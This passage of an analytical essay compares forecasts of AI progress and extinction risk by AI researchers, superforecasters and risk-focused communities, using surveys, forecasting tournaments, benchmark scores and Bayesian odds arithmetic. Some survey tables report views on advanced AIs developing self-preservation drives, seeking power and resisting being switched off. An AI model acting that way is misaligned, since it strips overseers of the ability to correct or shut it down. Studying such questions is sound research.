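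The attempt closely matched the ESPAI task. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it tried its model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and that the agents solved Navier–Stokes after about 88 hours. It is less clear that they did so without human input, because *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents. Two mathematicians outside the company had also worked on the problem for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI thought it unlikely that data from their work had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

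Most of that doubt disappeared on 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds more results (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the model had made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, fully solving 63% of the 372 and proving special cases of another 27%. The 372 included 90 from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. AI had therefore very probably met even a strict reading of the task by October 2026, 24 years before the researchers' 50% date.

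Respondents had also expected it to take 22 years for AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. The October results meet the proving part of that description about 19 years earlier than forecast. Leech and colleagues put at least three of the results at the level of work that wins a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. But the task also required AI to come up with the theorems, which the October release did not test because OpenAI had given its model the problems.

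The most famous result of the year is a weaker test of the forecast because it involved more human input than the ESPAI task allows. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof checkers the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

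The researchers' error is slightly larger under ESPAI's definition of "feasible", because it counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the task was feasible by about September 2025, two years after the survey.

### Four other tasks from the 2023 survey

For some of the other tasks, the closest evidence with known dates comes from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 means performance equal to that of human experts. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues to fix. The forecasts below are from Grace and colleagues, and the benchmark scores are from Epoch AI.

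| Task | Researchers' 50% date | Closest dated result | Did AI do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026, and the October release | Yes, by October 2026 |
| Prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | 2045 | OpenAI's October 2026 release | Yes for the proofs |
| Download and fine-tune an open-source language model | By 2028 | 1.13 on RE-Bench, end of 2025 | Very probably |
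| Build a website that handles payments | By 2028 | 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | The benchmark doesn't test this |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 2035 | 1.13 on RE-Bench, end of 2025 | The benchmark doesn't test this |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | 2042 | 1.13 on RE-Bench, end of 2025 | The benchmark doesn't test this |

One RE-Bench problem, fine-tuning a small language model, is close to the ESPAI task, although the benchmark supplies some starting code. RE-Bench problems are well defined and give quick feedback. Replicating or writing a paper takes more, including choosing a method, noticing when an experiment has gone wrong and explaining the result. AI may well have become able to do these tasks too by December 2026, but a benchmark score can't show when.

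The table probably makes researchers look worse than a complete scoring would. Only three years have passed since the survey, so a forecast of 2045 can already be shown to be too late, but not too early. If researchers were too optimistic about folding laundry, for example, that may not become clear until the 2030s. AI Impacts also kept every task from its 2016 survey, including any that AI could already do, and its fitted curves begin on the survey date, so the dates for those tasks were bound to be late.

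Respondents' 50% date of 2050 for AI solving a long-standing mathematics problem also leaves some chance of success by 2026. They gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027. HLMI would have to solve open problems in mathematics too, so if their answers were consistent, they gave the mathematics task at least the same chance, and an event to which they gave odds of perhaps one in ten came true. But their answers were not fully consistent, because they expected HLMI in 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve a long-standing problem. The chance they would have given the mathematics task by 2027 may therefore have been lower than 10%.

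Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were wrong by more than two decades, but their HLMI date is not necessarily wrong by as much. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, considers the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. Mathematics is unusually well suited to current training methods, because a computer can check whether a proof is right and reward the model accordingly. The Straits Times noted that this is much harder in fields such as creative writing or ethics, where people disagree about what a good answer is. The results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that researchers underestimated AI in that field, and weaker evidence that HLMI will come sooner than they thought.

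### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

ESPAI does not show whether other people would have made more accurate forecasts than the researchers it surveyed. Two forecasting contests give better evidence, because people with different backgrounds answered the same questions.

From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast AI performance on benchmarks, including MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. AI experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. But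 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The two sources may be referring to different experts, so the contest is better evidence that both groups underestimated progress than of which group did worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives a clearer comparison. Its 2025 review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. Four were about AI progress. Three of these concerned scores on MATH, the MMLU exam questions and the QuALITY reading test, and the fourth concerned when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, about five years before the experts had expected and ten years before the superforecasters had.

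The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

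The experts did better than the superforecasters, although the Olympiad result surprised both groups. A reasonable estimate is that the four outcomes were between two and four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, but that is valid only if the tests are independent. The same improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one test than four.

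Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were closer to the actual results only in AI.

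This weakens the case for the information explanation. People who choose a field may tend to expect a lot from its technology, and AI could be a field where that optimism happened to be justified. The AI experts may also have known more about AI, but four related questions aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

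The review also found that more accurate forecasters gave neither higher nor lower estimates of existential risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so someone who understood AI very well could still have scored poorly by misjudging other subjects, such as hydrogen prices. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that better forecasters in general don't tend toward either side's view of extinction risk, but it doesn't show whether people who are better at forecasting AI do.

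The tournament's experts included AI researchers as well as people who study existential risk, so their better results on AI can't be credited to the risk-focused communities alone.

### How risk-focused forecasters did on 2025

The 421 respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey, most of whom expected HLMI soon and worried about its effects, also made forecasts that have since come due. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

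| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents forecast well. They were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing these results with the tournament's is not quite fair to the superforecasters, who made their forecasts before ChatGPT and had to look three years ahead. Forecasting one year ahead is much easier, especially when scores are already rising quickly.

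The respondents predicted events outside the benchmarks less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from a starting figure that was several months old. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only 0.6% did. Even people who thought AI was advancing very quickly underestimated how fast companies and consumers would start paying for it and overestimated how much the public would worry.

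Some questions came closer to the subject of catastrophe. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be in four areas, and OpenAI later dropped one of them, persuasion. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better:

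(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but on the weapons question, a group that most people would consider alarmist underestimated the danger by a wide margin.

Epoch AI also split the respondents by their timelines. On the five benchmarks, those who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). If short timelines came from a better understanding of AI progress, the people who held them should have scored higher than the others, but they didn't. However, one year is a short test, and most people in both groups came from the same risk-focused communities, so the results don't directly show how conference authors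 would have done.

Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421. Other forecasters from the risk-focused communities expected fast progress but still underestimated it. Eli Lifland underestimated progress on benchmarks before mid-2022, and his group underestimated the speed-up in AI research in November 2026.

### Why these results say little about extinction

People can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about whether rising benchmark scores mean AI is getting close to doing everything people do, which a correct forecast for FrontierMath cannot settle.

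Benchmark results, and even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, are mainly evidence about when HLMI will arrive. They are much weaker evidence about whether it will cause a disaster such as human extinction. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether that proof marked the beginning of superintelligence. Even if it did, we still wouldn't know whether people could control that superintelligence. The skeptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study already agreed that AI would probably outperform people at most work by 2100, so faster progress mainly confirms what both groups expected.

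Bayes' rule shows why new evidence may leave such a disagreement intact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

At the end of that study, the median concerned participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. If both had agreed that the mathematics results of 2026 were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, the concerned participant would have moved to 33% and the skeptic to 0.24%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of about 210, and the gap in percentage points would have grown from 20 to 33. The ratio between their odds shrinks only if the skeptic treats the evidence as a stronger sign of catastrophe than the concerned participant does.

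The absence of a catastrophe so far also does little to show which group was right. If a 20% risk by 2100 were spread evenly over the years from 2023, it would come to about 0.3% a year, or 1% by December 2026. The concerned participant would therefore have given a 99% chance of no catastrophe in that period, and the skeptic almost 100%.

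## What the shift can show about information and selection

The changes after ChatGPT don't support either information or selection as an explanation until we separate people's initial views from what they have since learned. A gap between two groups can narrow without either group learning from the other, and it can widen even when both learn the same thing and interpret it the same way.

### Two parts of an estimate

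In the terms of Bayes' rule,

a person's odds = prior odds × weight of the evidence taken in

The prior odds are the odds the person would have given without the evidence, and the weight is how strongly the evidence points toward the event. Evidence a person never encountered has a weight of 1 for that person, so it does not change their odds.

Dividing one group's odds by the other's gives

ratio of odds = ratio of priors × ratio of weights

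Selection makes the groups' priors differ because different people join each group, and information makes their weights differ because one group has taken in more evidence. A survey measures only the product of prior and weight. If one group's odds are eight times the other's, the priors could account for the whole difference, the weights could account for it, or the priors could differ by a factor of two and the weights by a factor of four.

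Suppose researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, in line with the lower ESPAI median from 2022, and the risk-focused communities put it at 30%, in line with the higher of Bensinger's two medians from 2021. The researchers' odds are 1 to 19 and the communities' are 3 to 7, which is about 8.1 times as high.

| What happens | Researchers | Risk-focused | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
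| Starting point | 5% | 30% | 25 | 8.1 |
| Public news doubles everyone's odds | 9.5% | 46% | 37 | 8.1 |
| The news doubles only the researchers' odds | 9.5% | 30% | 20 | 4.1 |
| Evidence multiplies only the researchers' odds by 8.1 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Evidence multiplies everyone's odds by 100 | 84% | 98% | 14 | 8.1 |

If the news doubles both groups' odds, the gap between their estimates grows by 12 percentage points, even though they agree completely about what the news means. If the risk-focused communities had expected the news and already counted it, only the researchers' estimates change, and the gap narrows but most of it remains. Closing it fully would take evidence that multiplies the researchers' odds by about eight, or three doublings, while the other group's odds stay the same.

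In the last row, the gap closes for a different reason. The evidence is strong enough to bring the groups within 14 points of each other, even though their priors are as far apart as ever. This could well happen with timelines, because a machine that can do every job would persuade almost anyone, whatever they had believed before.

The actual updates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys were smaller than any of these. Researchers' estimated chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 rose from perhaps 40% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. For risk, ten hypothetical respondents who answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 12%, 20%, 40% and 70% would have a mean of 15.7% and a median of 5%, matching the 2022 answers to the first extinction question. Doubling each respondent's odds would raise the mean to 22.3%. The surveys are consistent with a rise of at most about three points,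 which in this example corresponds to multiplying the odds by 1.4.

News of ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not double the odds researchers gave to extinction, let alone multiply them by eight. But the contrast with their timelines is less sharp than a shift of thirteen years suggests, because the timeline update was modest in terms of odds and the 2022 samples were too small to rule out a risk update nearly as large.

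### What each explanation predicts

| | Information | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Once the evidence is public, researchers move toward the risk-focused dates, which move less | Both groups shorten their waits in similar proportions |
| Risk | Researchers who take in the arguments become more worried, and the ratio of odds shrinks | The ratio of odds stays about the same, even if both groups become more worried |
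| The same people over time | Views change when people encounter the arguments | Views differ beforehand and change little afterward |
| New entrants | People who join the risk-focused communities start with the same views as other researchers | They are already more worried when they join |

The record on timelines fits either explanation, depending on the starting date. After mid-2022, forecasters and researchers shortened their expected waits by broadly similar proportions, but over the whole period from 2020, the forecasters moved before the researchers. Information alone also does not easily explain why Eli Lifland's forecast date came 12 years closer after mid-2022, since he had little reason to move it that far if he had already counted the news.

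Nobody has surveyed people as they join the risk-focused communities and again a few years later. The peer-reviewed report of the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) provides some evidence about newcomers to machine learning. The share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance was 57.8% overall, 54.4% among people with at least five years in their field, 51.4% among those with at least ten, and 48% among those with at least twenty. Since the median respondent had about five years in their field, the share among those with less experience must be around 61%.

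Newer researchers were somewhat more worried than veterans. Selection could explain this if the field now attracts people who take AI's dangers more seriously. Differences in information could also explain it, because newer researchers may have trained on more impressive systems, or veterans may have grown skeptical after watching earlier waves of excitement fade.

The median answer to the extinction questions was 10% for respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia and 5% for those who did it in North America or Europe, which is another hint that background matters. Both groups publish at the same venues and can read the same papers, so different technical evidence is not an obvious cause. However, the median answer to the question about extremely bad outcomes was 5% for every region, so I would not put much weight on the difference on extinction.

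### Joining a group and learning from it

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* had already considered both explanations. It points out that if groups' timelines differ, either some groups have more information or their forecasts contain biases. It also describes how selection can make a field too optimistic even if no individual guesses in a biased way. If people's guesses are noisy and only those with the most optimistic guesses enter the field, the field as a whole will be too optimistic.

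This effect can be large. Suppose 100 students guess when human-level AI will arrive, and their guesses form a bell curve around 2060 with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the ten with the earliest dates go into AI safety, their average date will be about 2034, even if they know no more than the other 90 and are not especially anxious.

But a gap like this should mostly disappear once people share their estimates. Each of the ten would learn that 90 equally informed people had guessed later dates, and would have good reason to move toward them. Differences in basic assumptions are harder to remove this way. Most of the disagreement among participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study remained at the end, so noisy guesses were probably not the main cause there.

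AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for selection effects in a collection of past predictions. The median date predicted by people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was around two decades earlier than the median for other AI researchers. Selection would produce a gap in this direction, but so would a better understanding of AGI among the people working on it.

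The shape of the forecasts doesn't show why AGI researchers expect AI sooner than the wider field does, either. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares three possible causes. If AGI researchers underestimate how long projects take, all their predicted waits should be shorter by the same fraction. If selection is responsible, their forecasts should look like the early end of the wider field's forecasts. Greater expertise might produce a narrower range or rule out certain dates. In practice, the three patterns would look much alike, and all of them roughly fit the data.

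A more serious difficulty is that someone's prior can determine what evidence they later see. Suppose two students, Fay and Gus, initially put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 10% and 5%, respectively. Fay is just worried enough to read a book on the subject, and its arguments multiply her odds by four, which raises her estimate to 31%. Gus never reads it and stays at 5%.

Fay's odds are now about 8.4 times Gus's, with a factor of 2.1 from their different priors and a factor of 4 from the book. If Gus read the book and found it equally convincing, he would rise to 17% and the ratio of their odds would fall back to 2.1, which would remove most of the gap. But if Fay had started at 5% like Gus, she would never have opened the book, and there would be no gap. The shares of the gap that depend on reading and on priors therefore add up to more than 100%.

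Early exposure to the arguments is therefore both selection and information, and the percentage of the gap that comes from each depends on what we imagine changing. Someone deciding whether to explain AI risk to researchers needs to know what would happen if Gus read the book. Someone deciding how far to trust the typical estimate in risk-focused communities should care more about why Fay read it. They should also ask whether she read the best replies, because a one-sided reading list can make even a careful reader overconfident.

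### People who had thought about it more

The 2023 ESPAI asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts, the five options were "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this"), "a little" (the subject had come up in conversation a few times), "a moderate amount" (they read about it now and again), "a lot" (they had thought enough to have their own views), and "a great deal" (it was a particular interest).

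People in the top two categories gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those in the bottom two. The information explanation is that the first group had found good arguments for worrying, while the selection explanation is that worry had led them to the subject.

Going from 5% to 9% multiplies the odds by 1.9, slightly less than one doubling, while the gap between researchers at 5% and risk-focused people at 30% is three doublings. Even if thinking caused the whole difference between 5% and 9%, getting every researcher to think a lot about the subject would leave most of the gap with risk-focused people. But the comparison may understate how much the specific arguments for extinction risk would change estimates, because a researcher could think a lot about social impacts such as unemployment or inequality without ever considering those arguments.

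The 5% estimate from people who had thought little about the question is the survey's closest measure of researchers' priors, though an imperfect one because these people had also lived through a year of news about ChatGPT. If the information explanation is right, the 5% is only a first guess, so a good argument could change it a lot. If the selection explanation is right, the important point is how low the estimate starts. Newcomers in the Harvard audience started much higher with just as little exposure to the arguments, although they had chosen to attend a talk about extinction.

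The question about extremely bad outcomes complicates the selection explanation. People who had thought more about advanced AI and people who had thought less both gave those outcomes a median chance of 5%, but those who had thought more gave extremely good outcomes a higher median chance, 15% against 10%. If people thought about the subject mainly out of fear, we would expect those who had thought more to be more pessimistic about both. A simpler possibility is that people think more about advanced AI if they expect it to matter a great deal, for better or worse.

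Another comparison by Grace and colleagues is too unreliable to use. In it, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. This is inconsistent with a median of 5% for both groups, because if 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median must also be above 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict with the medians in a similar way.

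### Other reasons a gap can seem to narrow

People can give the same news different weights. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies the central disagreement as whether scaling up current methods will be enough for AGI. GPT-4 probably looked like expected progress to a researcher who had always thought scaling would be enough, and was more of a shock to one who had doubted it. A third researcher might see GPT-4 as a better version of a kind of model that can never reach AGI.

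If the news multiplies the researchers' odds by 2 and the risk-focused communities' odds by 1.2, the ratio of the communities' odds to the researchers' falls from 8.1 to 4.9. The gap narrows even though both groups learned the news on the same day, so a narrowing gap doesn't by itself show that researchers were catching up on evidence the communities already had.

Newcomers can change a group's typical view even if no existing member changes their mind. This effect is probably small among the researchers. The share giving extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance was about 13 percentage points higher among the newest respondents than among those with at least twenty years in the field. Replacing a fifth of the sample with newcomers would therefore raise that share by less than three points, even if they replaced only veterans. Turnover could matter more in the risk-focused communities, which are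 much smaller. If ChatGPT drew in many people who were less worried than the founders, the typical estimate there would fall without anyone becoming less worried.

Expressing worry about AI also became more respectable in 2023. Someone counting signatures on open letters could mistake this for researchers moving toward the views of the risk-focused communities, but it should affect ESPAI much less, because respondents were promised that the results would be anonymized.

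A similar filter applies to timelines. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical authors who each write a book about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest may have no reason to, so a reader who collects predictions from the books finds only early dates. According to *self assessment in expert ai predictions*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a 1973 poll of people working in or around AI produced much later dates than those experts had volunteered. That is only one poll, but it is a good reason to be careful when comparing ESPAI with forecasters who choose to publish their dates. If people with later dates began publishing theirs too, the gap between the survey and the published forecasts would seem to close.

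Media attention can raise estimates by making people count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an impressive demonstration should multiply someone's odds by 1.2. If that person reads ten articles about it and treats each as new evidence, the odds are multiplied by 1.2¹⁰, or about six. Few researchers would make such a crude mistake, but a year of headlines can easily make a technology feel closer than the systems justify. This effect should fade as coverage declines, but a survey taken during the excitement can't show whether it does.

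### The case for information

The information explanation is strongest for timelines. Researchers changed their dates only after a public demonstration that anyone could try, and their task forecasts changed mostly for language, where the new evidence was. The forecasters who had reacted earlier were also somewhat better at predicting AI progress, at least on the few questions that allow a comparison.

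On risk, the best evidence for this side is that many researchers know little about the arguments. Among the academics in Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, 30% had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field concludes that this unfamiliarity appears to influence how people judge the risk, and that communication about AI safety should begin with the basic concepts.

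But Field's other results suggest that the concepts are not quite what the academics were missing. Respondents also rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5:

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
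| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Most of the academics did not know the term "instrumental convergence", yet they were nearly as likely as the safety researchers to expect self-preservation drives, one of its main predictions. The groups disagreed much more about whether people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. If researchers are missing an argument, it is more likely to concern why shutting down an advanced AI could be difficult. These averages are only a rough guide, since the survey had a 10% response rate and the safety group had about ten people at most, largely from a single fellowship.

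Learning more about how current systems work might also make some of the most concerned respondents less worried, since Field found that this group was slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. However, one of the concepts was Markov random fields, a statistical tool with no obvious bearing on whether AI will cause extinction.

### The case for selection

The selection explanation fits the risk estimates better. By October 2023 almost everyone in AI had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many had seen prominent colleagues warn of extinction, but the survey's typical answers to the extinction questions were the same as before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, skeptics who had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject still put the risk near 0.1%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds the same pattern inside organizations, where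 people with similar training and the same data often disagree sharply about timelines and risk.

The beliefs of Field's respondents also clustered. Those who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could turn a system off, and they tended to want AGI soon. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to hold the opposite views. Wanting AGI soon is a preference, not technical knowledge, so its link to the other beliefs suggests that general attitudes to technology are involved. But the preference could also follow from those beliefs, since a person who thinks AI is safe has less reason to want AGI delayed.

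Safety researchers were also one point more likely to agree that some AIs may deserve moral concern, and knowing about instrumental convergence would not lead anyone to that view. Either people with unusual moral interests go into AI safety, which is selection in the sense used here, or researchers pick up these interests from colleagues after they enter the field.

None of this shows that either the skeptics or the researchers are right. Both groups are self-selected, and someone who joined a field because of a strong prior belief may have had very good reasons for it.

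### Information for timelines, priors for risk

A mixed view is that information explains most of the gap in timelines, while priors or values explain most of the gap in risk. On this view, every new model is a public test of how capable AI has become, so people with very different priors about timelines keep receiving the same strong evidence. Tests of whether AI will cause extinction are much harder to find, so the weights stay close to 1 and people's risk estimates remain near where they began.

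The ESPAI answers fit this fairly well. Researchers' dates for HLMI changed after 2022, but their views on what would happen after its arrival did not. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought they would often surprise people. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance".

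Most researchers already accepted that advanced AI would be capable and hard to predict. Many doubted that it would seek power, an assumption Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe depends on. ChatGPT provided strong evidence about capability and predictability but little about power-seeking, so a researcher could have learned a lot from it and reasonably kept the same estimate of extinction risk.

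Values may matter too, though they are easy to confuse with priors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that two people who accept the same forecast may still make different decisions because they weigh harms and benefits differently. Values affect what people want done about AI more than they affect probability estimates, but they can affect those estimates too, because questions about "extremely bad" outcomes leave respondents to decide what counts. Someone who would be content for AI to run the world, as long as people lived well, may not count the loss of human control as extremely bad.

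The mixed view has two problems. First, timelines and risk are connected, because anyone who shares Bengio's worry about running out of time should raise their risk estimate when their timeline shortens. If most researchers reject that reasoning, the mixed view is incomplete without an explanation of why they do. Second, the contrast it is meant to explain may be partly due to chance, because the 2022 samples were small.
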